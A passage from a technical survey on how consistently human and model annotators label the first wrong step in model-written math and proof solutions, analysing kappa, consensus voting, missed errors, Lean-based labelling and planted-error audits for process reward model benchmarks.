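Multiplying the rates at which the two annotators give each answer, then adding up the products, gives p_e. Suppose two annotators each label 100 solutions, answering −1 for 50 of them and naming each of five steps 10 times. If they gave these answers at random, they would match on 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30 of the solutions. If they actually match on 79, kappa is (0.79 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.70.

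Suppose that in 11 of the 21 mismatches both annotators found an error but named different steps. They then agree on the simpler question of whether a solution is flawed for 90 of the 100 solutions. Chance agreement on that question is 0.50, so kappa is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for locating the error using the same marks. A kappa therefore means little unless we know which question it refers to.

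Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the solutions. Alpha works with more than two annotators and with solutions that some annotators skipped.

In their basic forms, all three measures ignore how far apart the marked steps are. If one annotator marks step 3 and another marks step 4, this counts as just as much disagreement as if the second had marked step 13. Alpha can be adapted to penalise larger gaps more heavily, but a researcher would have to set the penalty for −1 separately. The indices −1 and 0 are only one apart, but −1 means "no error" and 0 means "wrong from the first step", which are very different verdicts.

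Kappa also uses the same p_e for solutions of every length, even though two guesses are more likely to match on a three-step solution than on a twenty-step one. None of the measures uses the true location of the error, so annotators who all overlook it still get a perfect agreement score.

*PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, repeats the common convention that a kappa above 0.8 means near-perfect agreement. Thresholds like this don't account for how many answers were possible or how unevenly annotators used them, and both can change kappa a great deal.

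### High raw agreement with a low kappa

Uesato and colleagues measured agreement on two sets of solutions to grade-school problems. The last row of the table follows from the two figures above it and isn't in their paper.

| | Training solutions | Solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which step is the first wrong one? | Is the whole solution correct? |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 87% |
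| Kappa | 0.915 | 0.34 |
| Implied chance agreement | about 0.06 | about 0.80 |

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives chance agreement as p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ). For the training solutions, this is 0.005 / 0.085, or about 0.06. The result is imprecise because 0.005 is a small difference between two rounded numbers, and the unrounded figures could give anything from 0 to 0.12. The solutions had a little over six steps on average, so annotators had about seven possible answers, including −1. If they had used seven answers equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.14, so the true value is probably near the top of the range. This makes little difference to kappa, which would still be 0.91 if chance agreement were 0.14.

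We can also use the 92% agreement rate to roughly estimate how accurate a single annotator was. If annotators made mistakes independently and never gave the same wrong answer, each would have been right about 96% of the time, since 0.96² is 0.92. If they shared some mistakes, their accuracy could have been lower. Single-annotator accuracy matters because Uesato and colleagues collected duplicate labels for only 20% of the training problems, so most problems had only one annotator each.

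For the solutions with right answers, the implied chance agreement is 0.53 / 0.66 = 0.803, and rounding barely affects it. With only two possible answers, a figure this high means that annotators gave one of them most of the time. If each annotator flagged the same share f of the solutions as flawed, then f² + (1 − f)² = 0.803, which gives f = 0.11. From f and the raw agreement, we can reconstruct the verdicts on 100 typical solutions.

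| | Annotator B: flawed | Annotator B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: flawed | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Annotator A: correct | 6.5 | 82.4 |

When one annotator accepted a solution, the other accepted it 93% of the time. But when one annotator flagged a solution as flawed, the other did so only 41% of the time.

The trace-error rates in the same paper support this. For each of ten models, Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge 200 solutions with right answers. Across the models, the average share flagged was 8.0%, while both annotators flagged 2.4% and at least one flagged 13.6%. These figures don't match the reconstruction exactly, but they suggest even less overlap, since both annotators flagged fewer than one in five of the solutions that anyone flagged. For the best model, which had a trace-error rate of 3.4%, at least one annotator flagged 6.8% of the solutions, or about 14 of 200, but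 both flagged none.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to subtler errors in solutions with right answers, but kappa would have fallen considerably even if the errors had been no subtler. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Situation | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the first error in training solutions | 92% | about 0.06 | 0.915 |
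| Two possible answers, used equally often | 92% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Two possible answers, one used 11% of the time | 92% | 0.803 | 0.59 |
| The same, with more disagreements | 87% | 0.803 | 0.34 |

The skew lowers kappa from 0.915 to 0.59 with no change in raw agreement, because annotators who nearly always answer "correct" will often match by chance. The extra disagreements cause the smaller remaining fall, from 0.59 to 0.34. Making the changes in a different order would divide the fall differently, because each disagreement lowers kappa more when the answers are skewed, but the skew accounts for a large part of the fall in either case.

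The drop in raw agreement does give some support to Uesato and colleagues' explanation. Two annotators who name the same first error also agree that the solution is flawed, so on the training solutions they must have agreed at least 92% of the time about whether a solution was flawed, compared with 87% on the solutions with right answers. However, the 92% may be slightly too high, because Uesato and colleagues calculated it after removing inconsistent annotators, on the same solutions they had used to identify those annotators. They expect the bias to be small because the annotators' agreement rates fell into two fairly distinct groups, with few borderline cases.

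The 0.34 reflects a real problem, which is that when one reader marks a solution "flawed", a second reader will often not confirm it. This may be tolerable for a rough comparison of trace-error rates between models if the differences are large. It is more serious for anyone who wants to know which particular solutions are flawed.

### Agreement in other studies

Five other studies are useful for comparison, including Tyen and colleagues' labelling of rule-bound tasks and the teachers' marking of grade-school solutions. *GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) used Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake to test a method for guiding a model's reasoning. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians checked the steps in medical reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) tests reward models for systems that handle both images and text, and includes some mathematical questions.

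| Study | What annotators judged | Who judged how much | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | First major mistake in grade-school solutions | 2 annotators, 100 solutions | κ = 0.93 |
| Tyen and colleagues | First mistake in four rule-bound tasks | At least 3 non-experts per solution, 300 solutions per task | α = 0.979 to 0.998 |
| *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* | First error in grade-school solutions | 2 teachers per solution, about 100 solutions | κ = 0.75 |
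| *MedPRMBench* | Whether each step is wrong | 2 physicians, 5,763 steps | 84.7%, κ = 0.691 |
| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Whether a response with the right answer is correct, including its reasoning | 3 annotators per response | All three agreed on 61%, later 75% |

The physicians agreed slightly less often than Uesato and colleagues' annotators did on solutions with right answers (84.7% against 87%), yet their kappa is twice as high. Their implied chance agreement is only 0.505, which means that they used "wrong" and "not wrong" about equally often, and this lack of skew raises kappa. The physicians were also reviewing error labels that a system had already proposed, and it counted as agreement if both accepted a proposal. They might have agreed less if each had started from unmarked steps.

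The kappa of 0.93 from Khalifa and colleagues is harder to reconcile with 0.34, because their annotators also checked grade-school solutions with right answers and also had reference solutions. Two annotators first labelled 100 solutions to test agreement, and one of them then labelled all 400 and flagged 28, or 7%. If the 100 solutions were typical, a kappa of 0.93 means the annotators disagreed on roughly one. A second disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.85.

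The figure is therefore fragile, but two annotators who disagree once or twice in 100 solutions are still far more consistent than Uesato and colleagues' annotators. Two people may agree on what counts as a "major mistake" more easily than a larger group would. This would make their labels consistent without showing that other readers would count the same mistakes as major.

Agreement was highest in the study by Tyen and colleagues, whose annotators had guidelines but no special expertise. Their tasks, such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects, leave little room for interpretation, and 85% of the solutions had wrong answers, so most contained an error that affected the result. Under these conditions, people without mathematical training can label first errors very consistently. They can still miss the same errors, though, as on the arithmetic task, where alpha was 0.984 but only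 238 solutions had a marked mistake while 255 had wrong answers.

The teachers' kappa of 0.75 covers both flawed solutions and rephrased reference solutions. If half the solutions were correct and the errors in the rest were spread evenly over five steps, chance agreement would be 0.30, as in the earlier example, and the teachers would have agreed on about 83% of solutions. They probably agreed on nearly all the rephrased reference solutions, since they could see the originals. If so, they disagreed on around a third of the flawed ones. Only about 100 solutions were labelled twice, so kappa could easily be off by 0.1.

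Clearer instructions can raise agreement considerably. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75% after the researchers improved their instructions. These percentages look low partly because three people had to agree. When three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs matches, so the average agreement between two annotators was 0.61 + 0.39/3 = 74% before the change and 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 83% after it. The 83% is not far below Uesato and colleagues' 87% on a similar question.

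Pandit and colleagues describe the review rounds for Hard2Verify as "independent agreement checks", but they give no agreement rate in their account of the annotation. A rate would have been useful for showing how often experts differ on these proofs, which are the hardest in any of these datasets.

### ProcessBench's consensus rule

Zheng and colleagues kept a ProcessBench label only if three of at most five experts agreed on it. If the votes split 2–2–1, for example, they discarded the solution. The table shows how many experts it took to reach three matching answers on the solutions they kept.

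| Source of problems | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed a fourth | Flawed: needed a fifth | Correct: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Agreement is much lower on flawed solutions than on correct ones, and it falls as the problems get harder. Some of the gap between flawed and correct solutions is expected, because there is only one way to call a solution correct but annotators could mark any of several steps as the first error. The table doesn't show whether the experts who disagreed marked different steps or whether some found no error at all. The difference matters because marking a neighbouring step is a much smaller failure than accepting a flawed solution.

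If we weight these figures by the number of solutions in each group, the first three experts agreed on 54% of the flawed solutions, 88% of the correct ones, and 66% of all the solutions the researchers kept. But the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the first three experts agreed on only about 46% (0.66 × 0.70) of all those they read.

Even on GSM8K's grade-school problems, the first three experts all agreed on only 81% of the solutions that were kept. When three people are not unanimous, at most one of the three possible pairs can match, so two experts agreed at most 87% of the time on average. Uesato and colleagues' annotators, who did not need doctorates, agreed on 92% of their grade-school solutions. This suggests that mathematical training alone is not enough to make annotators agree. It doesn't show that experts are worse at the task, because the two studies used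 different solutions and Uesato and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators.

The published rates also reveal how unevenly the difficulty is spread. As a simple model, suppose that every expert has the same probability q of giving the consensus answer on every solution, and that other answers never attract three votes. The chance of keeping a solution is then the chance that at least three out of five experts give the consensus answer:

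10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

Setting this to 0.70 gives a q of about 0.61. The first three experts would all give the consensus answer with probability q³, or 0.23. Dividing by 0.70 gives a predicted 32% of the kept solutions, about half of the 66% observed. The model must therefore be wrong, most likely because some solutions are much harder to label than others.

If q is instead 0.94 for half of the solutions and 0.45 for the other half, 70% of the solutions are also kept, and the result fits the figures well. Zheng and colleagues don't make either calculation, but both use only their published rates.

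| Experts needed for three to agree | Observed in kept solutions | Same q for every solution | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 32% | 66% |
| 4 | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 30% | 13% |

Other mixtures would fit about as well, and real solutions don't fall into two neat groups, but the example shows how discarding solutions can skew a dataset toward easy ones. Almost all the easy solutions are kept, but only 41% of the hard ones are, so hard solutions fall from half of the original set to 29% of the finished dataset. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have biased ProcessBench away from particularly challenging problems, though they say these may have been beyond the annotators' abilities.

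### What to do with disputed solutions

When annotators disagree, researchers can take a majority vote, discard the solution, or ask someone to decide (adjudication). The choice makes little difference on easy solutions, but on hard ones it affects which solutions stay in the dataset and how far their labels can be trusted.

Tyen and colleagues took the majority label whenever their annotators disagreed. This rarely mattered because their alpha was close to 1, but it would matter more for solutions where an obvious mistake follows a subtle one. Suppose half of all annotators find the true first error in such a solution, 30% mark a more noticeable later step, and the other 20% give scattered answers that never match. The table shows what would happen to 100 such solutions.

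| Rule | Right label | Label on the later step | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three annotators agree | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Three out of up to five agree, as in ProcessBench | 50 | 16 | 34 |

The stricter rule removes about a quarter of the wrong labels without losing any right ones, so the extra readings help. However, 16 of the 66 labels it keeps are wrong. Adding more annotators would help in this example because the right answer is the most common one. If more people chose the later step than the true first error, extra votes would make the wrong label more likely.

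Discarding disputed solutions makes sense when researchers have plenty of others and want a reliable answer key. It can remove solutions that have no clear answer, such as those to a badly worded problem. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues dropped problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. But annotators can also disagree because an error is hard to see. Removing these solutions raises measured agreement and makes the dataset less useful for testing whether people or models can find difficult errors.

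Annotators can also reconsider their answers before anyone discards the solution. In *LSR-Ben*, each of the three annotators had to explain what was wrong with the step they marked. If their answers conflicted, they saw the other annotators' labels and explanations. The researchers discarded about 15% of the data overall, half of ProcessBench's rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the problems differ and *LSR-Ben* accepted a label that two of three annotators shared.

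Showing annotators each other's reasons should help when one of them has overlooked something. In the 20! solution from PRM800K, an annotator who had marked step 14 would only need to read "2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000" to see that step 2 was already wrong. But annotators may give in to a colleague who sounds confident. Once they have seen each other's answers, their agreement no longer shows that they reached the same conclusion independently. Researchers should therefore report how often annotators agreed both before and after the exchange.

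Adjudicating disagreements keeps the hard solutions in the dataset. Uesato and colleagues collected duplicate labels for their validation set of 162 solutions and resolved the disagreements themselves. This is slow, but choosing between two proposed errors is usually easier than searching a whole solution for one. An adjudicator who knows that one annotator marked step 2 and another marked step 14 can check step 2 first and may not need to read any further.

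Adjudication helps only if the adjudicator is right. If three experts can't agree about a step in an Olympiad proof, a fourth may not do any better, and the final label will depend heavily on that person's standard of proof. Adjudicators who see only the disputed solutions also can't correct a mistake that all the annotators made. Reviewing every solution, as Pandit and colleagues did, can catch such mistakes, but is less likely to do so than a fresh reading.

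Adjudication also makes agreement figures harder to interpret. In *MedPRMBench*, a second physician checked and corrected the initial labels, and a further filter helped determine which labels were released. The kappa of 0.691 covers only the initial judgements. The released labels are probably better, but the kappa doesn't measure how much better.

Whichever method researchers choose, they could publish every annotator's answer with the final label. The ProcessBench entry that Zheng and colleagues print has only one label, so a reader can't tell whether the experts were unanimous or split three to two. Others could use the individual answers to measure how many steps apart the experts were and to score models separately on the disputed solutions. The researchers who build the dataset could also include the discarded solutions, marked as having no agreed answer, and have them reviewed later.

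## Errors that annotators miss or dispute

Agreement among annotators can't reveal an error they all overlook. Voting helps when most annotators would notice an error, but it makes a commonly overlooked error even more likely to be missed. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of overlooking an error, and those who notice it all mark the right step. Under ProcessBench's rule, the chance that at least three of five experts answer −1 (no error) is 68%, so the solution will probably enter the dataset as correct. That chance rises to 94% if each expert has an 80% chance of overlooking the error, and falls to 6% if each has a 20% chance.

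When annotators all make the same mistake, finding it takes evidence from outside the group. For example, the final answer may be wrong even though nobody marked a step. Other readers can audit the labels later, or a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) can test the steps. Researchers can also plant errors in the solutions before annotators see them.

### Wrong answers with no marked step

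Zheng and colleagues discarded under 1% of solutions, mostly to Olympiad-level problems, because the final answer was wrong but the experts had marked no error. They don't say what the 1% is a share of. If it covers all of the roughly 4,900 solutions the experts read, that is at most about 49 solutions. The dataset kept 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, so the experts would have found no error in at most about 3% of the wrong-answer solutions they read.

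The experts may have been right in these cases. At least three of them accepted a solution even though its final answer differed from the reference answer they had. Carelessness could easily explain one such verdict, but less easily three. The reference answer may have been wrong, or the language model that compared the answers may have treated two forms of the same number, such as 1/√2 and √2/2, as different. Lightman and colleagues report that errors in automatic grading also sent some correct solutions to PRM800K's annotators.

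Reference answers to hard questions can often be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or unphysical. ProcessBench uses different and mostly easier problems, so its rate of wrong reference answers is probably much lower, but even a small rate could account for many of the discarded cases.

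In the arithmetic task of BIG-Bench Mistake, annotators marked no step as wrong in at least 7% of the solutions with wrong answers. This is a clearer sign of missed errors because a program can calculate the right answers, so the reference answers are unlikely to be faulty.

Solutions with right answers give no such warning.

### Errors behind right answers

In ProcessBench, the trace-error rate rises with each harder source of problems.

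| Source of problems | Solutions with right answers | Annotators found an error | Trace-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues saw the same rise for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model had a notably higher rate than the others. These rates count only errors that three experts agreed on, so they leave out errors the experts missed and solutions they couldn't agree on. Flawed solutions were probably overrepresented among those discarded, because experts agreed about them less often than about correct ones.

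Newer models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 of the physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade complete arguments for competition problems with final answers. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but when the proof also had to be valid, o3's score fell by almost 30% and Gemini's by 8%.

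The ranges for four of the models that Uesato and colleagues tested show that these rates depend heavily on how many annotators must see an error for it to count. The last column of the table does not come from their paper.

| Model and method of choosing its answer | Both flagged | Average annotator | At least one flagged | Capture–recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, most frequent answer | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% | 50% |
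| Trained on final answers, ORM's choice | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% | 73% |
| Trained on worked solutions, most frequent answer | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 27% |
| Trained on worked solutions and then with an ORM, ORM's choice | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% | none |

Capture–recapture is a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Here each annotator's flags play the part of a catch. In the first row, the average annotator flagged 19.8% of the solutions and both flagged 7.9%, so each annotator found 7.9/19.8, or 40%, of the solutions that the other had flagged. If each also finds 40% of all the flawed solutions, the share that is flawed is

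19.8 × 19.8 / 7.9 ≈ 50%.

At least one annotator flagged 31.7%, so both would have missed an error in another 18%.

The second row shows that this estimate can't be trusted. When an ORM chose among the same model's solutions, annotators flagged fewer of the chosen solutions, yet the estimate rose from 50% to 73%. In the last row, the formula divides by zero. Some of this is noise, since 2.1% of 200 solutions is only about four.

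A more serious problem is that the method treats every flag as a real error. Suppose that only 7.5% of the solutions in the first row are flawed, and that each annotator flags 90% of the flawed solutions and 14% of the sound ones. Each annotator then flags 0.90 × 7.5 + 0.14 × 92.5 = 19.7% of the solutions, and both flag 0.81 × 7.5 + 0.0196 × 92.5 = 7.9%. The published figures therefore fit errors in 7.5% of the solutions about as well as errors in half of them.

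Uesato and colleagues print five flagged solutions, all by the model trained on final answers, and these show that false flags occur. One flag is on a blank line. Another is on a line that multiplies 60 cookies by $0.10 to get $6, where the only visible fault is stray digits in the calculator's output (0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.1). The other three solutions contain real mistakes. Five solutions are far too few to give a rate, but two doubtful flags among them make the estimate of 50% hard to believe.

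Some errors are harder to spot than others, which distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. Both annotators tend to find the obvious errors, so their flags overlap more and the estimated total is too low. Without knowing the size of either effect, we can't tell whether the true rate is above or below the estimate.

### Missed errors and disputed errors

Some disagreements end as soon as one annotator points out an error the other missed. Others continue because the annotators disagree about what a solution has to contain. The table gives five kinds of error that can cause either kind of disagreement, each in a solution that reaches the right answer.

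| Kind of error | Problem | What the solution does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | Find every prime p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime | One of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, so p = 3 | It ignores the cases p + 2 = 3 and p + 4 = 3 |
| True but unjustified claim | Find the largest number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n | 6 always divides it, and n = 2 gives exactly 6, so the answer is 6 | It gives no reason why 6 always divides n³ − n |
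| Misread problem | How many positive multiples of 7 are less than 50? | Counts those up to and including 50, and gets 7 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Compensating mistakes | Sam wants to sell 120 crates and sells 65. How far short is he? | 120 − 55 = 65, so he sold 65 and is 120 − 65 = 55 short | It subtracts 55 instead of 65, then treats the result as the number sold |
| Theorem used outside its conditions | Find the remainder when 2³⁴⁰ is divided by 341 | By Fermat's little theorem, the remainder is 1 | The theorem requires a prime, and 341 = 11 × 31 |

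The crate example is the bread problem from Uesato and colleagues, and the others are simple illustrations. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake in the bread solution, but few people who noticed it would defend subtracting 55.

The same is true of the solution that uses Fermat's little theorem, which says that if q is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(q−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by q. A reader who knows the theorem may accept the step without trying to factor 341. Knowing the right answer makes this more likely, because the remainder is in fact 1. The correct reason is that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, and so does its 34th power, 2³⁴⁰.

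An unjustified claim is more likely to cause a lasting dispute. Suppose a solution states without proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. This is true because n³ − n is the product of the consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1, which include an even number and a multiple of 3. One annotator may see this at once and accept the step, while another may object that the solution should have given the reason. Under Pandit and colleagues' guidelines, the step is wrong. In ProcessBench, it is wrong only if the missing reason affects the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues tell annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete.

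An omission or a misreading can lead to either kind of disagreement. In the prime problem, the missing cases give p = 1 and p = −1, neither of which is prime. One annotator might not notice that the solution skipped them, while another might notice but consider them too trivial to mention. Both would answer −1, meaning no wrong step. An annotator might also overlook the difference between "less than 50" and "up to 50", or decide that it doesn't matter because 50 is not a multiple of 7.

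When one annotator marks a step as wrong and another passes it, researchers could separate missed errors from disputes by showing the mark to the second annotator and seeing whether they change their answer, as Inglis and colleagues did with a calculus argument. For the first model in the table of ranges, 23.8% of the solutions were flagged by only one of the two annotators. Asking the other annotator about these would have shown how many were real errors.

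Without this kind of follow-up, it's easy to attribute disagreement to the wrong cause. *MathDebugger* reports kappas between 0.70 and 0.91 for different types of error in answers, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for errors in questions. It attributes the lowest values to real ambiguity about where one type ends and another begins. But annotators also agreed less about whether an answer was correct when the problems were harder, with kappa falling from 0.87 to 0.76. The labels for the harder problems were less skewed towards "correct", which would normally raise kappa. This drop could come from missed errors, but not from unclear boundaries between types.

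### How experts disagree about proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues give a better idea of what causes disagreement, because a coordinator reviewed the cases where two judges differed. Their 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

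Most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have resolved them. The guidelines already specified which omissions were acceptable in a correct proof, which may have prevented many disputes. Judges could decline to grade a proof that was too complicated, so the 90.4% agreement rate may overstate how often they would agree if they graded every proof.

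From this figure, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the chance p that a judge gives the wrong verdict. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p = 5%. This treats passing a flawed proof and rejecting a sound one as equally likely. If the disagreements come mainly from overlooked errors, however, most of the mistakes are on flawed proofs, which make up 57% of the dataset. Let m be the chance that a judge passes a flawed proof. If overlooked errors cause all the disagreements, then

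0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096,

and m is about 9%. An overall error rate of 5% can therefore hide a miss rate almost twice as high.

Both calculations assume that the judges make mistakes independently. If 5% of the proofs contained errors that no judge would notice, two judges could still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong on about 10% of the proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues mention the independence assumption, but they have no separate check on errors that both judges missed.

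Partway through the grading, the judges began to see summaries of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after this change, and took this as evidence that the summaries hadn't biased the judges. But if the summaries had helped the judges find many more of the errors that o4-mini could see, agreement should have risen, so the result doesn't support the judges' impression that they got better at finding errors.

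*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares grading by graduate teaching assistants, undergraduate teaching assistants and a language model. The graduates and undergraduates agreed on 86.7% of grades for solution quality, and when they disagreed, one had often overlooked an error. The graduates and the model agreed on only 67.3%. In many of their disagreements, the model had correctly found a mistake but penalised it more heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.

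Graders of research-level mathematics can also disagree because one of them lacks relevant knowledge. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders independently assessed answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of grades. The graders gave the same progress grade, from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of these and were within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The researchers examined the discrepancies and found that the second grader had sometimes rejected sound steps because they didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied.

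The researchers expect this to happen less with their main graders, who know more about the questions they grade. An annotator who checks solutions from many areas of mathematics lacks that advantage. If a solution relies on an unfamiliar theorem, the annotator has to look up the theorem, trust it, or mark as wrong a step that may be sound.

These studies asked for verdicts or grades, not for the first wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement on both in a small pilot, in which six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as agreement raised the second figure to 64.3%, so more than a third of the disagreements about location were only one step apart. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat approaches that the model tried and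 abandoned, and the researchers added a rule for these before the main study.

### Auditing the labels

No systematic audit of the labels in PRM800K or ProcessBench seems to have been published. Such an audit would take a random sample of the labels, have independent readers judge the solutions from scratch, and report how many labels they overturned.

A check for missed errors need not be large. ProcessBench has 1,179 solutions that the experts agreed were correct. If careful readers checked 200 of these at random and found no errors, the share with a missed error would probably be below 1.5%. If they found ten, the best estimate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. The readers would also need to check whether the solutions with a marked error have the right step marked.

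The closest published work is on the physics solutions, where physicists labelled 174 of the 237. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated each of the 237 until they reached a label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions that both labelled. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

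Yeadon and colleagues report that this adjudication determined 42 of the 237 final labels. It determined 16 of the 24 labels on right-answer solutions with an error (67%), but only 26 of the other 213 (12%). So the labels on trace errors depend mostly on one person's decisions, with some help from other models. Those labels may still be correct, but this dependence shows how hard it is to build a reliable answer key for these errors.

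A model has also screened some of PRM800K's labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) used a version of DeepSeek-R1 to classify the errors in steps that annotators had rated −1. The researchers dropped any step in which the model found no error. Some of those steps may have been mislabeled, but in others the model may have missed a real error. Annotators may also have rejected some correct steps because their instructions required them to reject steps that needed pencil and paper. The filter may improve the training data, but the number of steps it removes does not measure how often annotators were wrong.

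Models can find errors that people miss, but they need checking too. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. Their grades correlated highly, and the paper suggests that the grader could catch details that people overlook. It still recommends human checking as well when the accuracy of individual grades matters.

### What a proof assistant can show

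A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference in a formal proof, and fatigue and familiarity don't affect its results. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label 10,634 proofs without human annotators. A language model wrote each step in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean's formal language, without seeing Lean's response. If Lean accepted every formal step and a second model confirmed that the prose matched, all the steps were labelled correct. Otherwise, the first step that failed and every later step were labelled incorrect.

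The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the proofs without the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99 of them.

| Label from the Lean procedure | Proofs | Claude's verdict differed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 47 | 20 (43%) |

The two labels differ so much because a formal step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. For example, the model may have cited a true theorem in the wrong form or left too much to Lean's automatic tools. In a second check, Claude judged 77% to 93% of the steps with such formal problems to be sound, depending on the type of problem. The researchers removed these proofs. They kept the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error, although Claude also found no fault in 13 of 30 steps from each. Claude may have missed some real errors, so these figures don't establish how many of the labels are wrong.

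The pattern suggests that Lean would be better at finding correct steps that annotators marked as wrong than at finding errors they missed. A faithful formal version that passes is good reason to overturn a label that marks the step as wrong, but if it fails, someone must check whether the fault lies in the mathematics or the formal version. Lean would also be little help with disputes about missing reasons. For example, a formal proof that 6 divides n³ − n must include the argument that the original solution left out.

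Auditing existing solutions would be harder than building LeanPRM, where the same model wrote both versions of each proof. For ProcessBench, someone would have to translate another model's argument into Lean without silently correcting its mistakes.

### Planting errors

When researchers insert errors themselves, they don't have to decide afterwards what is wrong with a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) starts from correct reference proofs and inserts errors that should each lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts independently graded the altered proofs. Their scores were within one point of each other in 85% of cases, with a weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more heavily, of 0.76. The researchers can also compare each expert's score with the intended one.

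For first-error annotation, researchers could mix solutions with planted errors and solutions they know to be sound into the ordinary work. The flawed ones would show how often annotators detect an error (d), and the sound ones would show how often they flag a solution without one (f). If annotators flag a share F of the ordinary solutions, the share that is really flawed is

(F − f) / (d − f).

For the first model in the table of ranges, F was 19.8%. If d is 40% and f is 0, the formula gives 50%, the same as capture–recapture. If d is 90% and f is 14%, it gives about 7.5%, as in the alternative explanation. Testing annotators on planted errors and known sound solutions could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

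This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. Pandit and colleagues and Yeadon and colleagues both warn that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models actually make. If they are easier to find, d will be too high and the estimated share of flawed solutions too low. Researchers could reduce this problem by using natural errors whose location is beyond dispute, such as the false factorisation in the 20! solution. But errors that someone has already found may also be easier to spot than those that everyone has missed.

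## What label errors do to reward models and benchmarks

If a label in a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a verifier that gives the right answer loses credit. Wrong labels in training data can teach a process reward model (PRM) to repeat the mistake.

### The highest score a perfect verifier can get

Papers usually calculate ProcessBench's F1 for each of the four sources of problems and report the average. F1 is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, one PRM discussed below accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the first errors. Its F1 is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 49.5.

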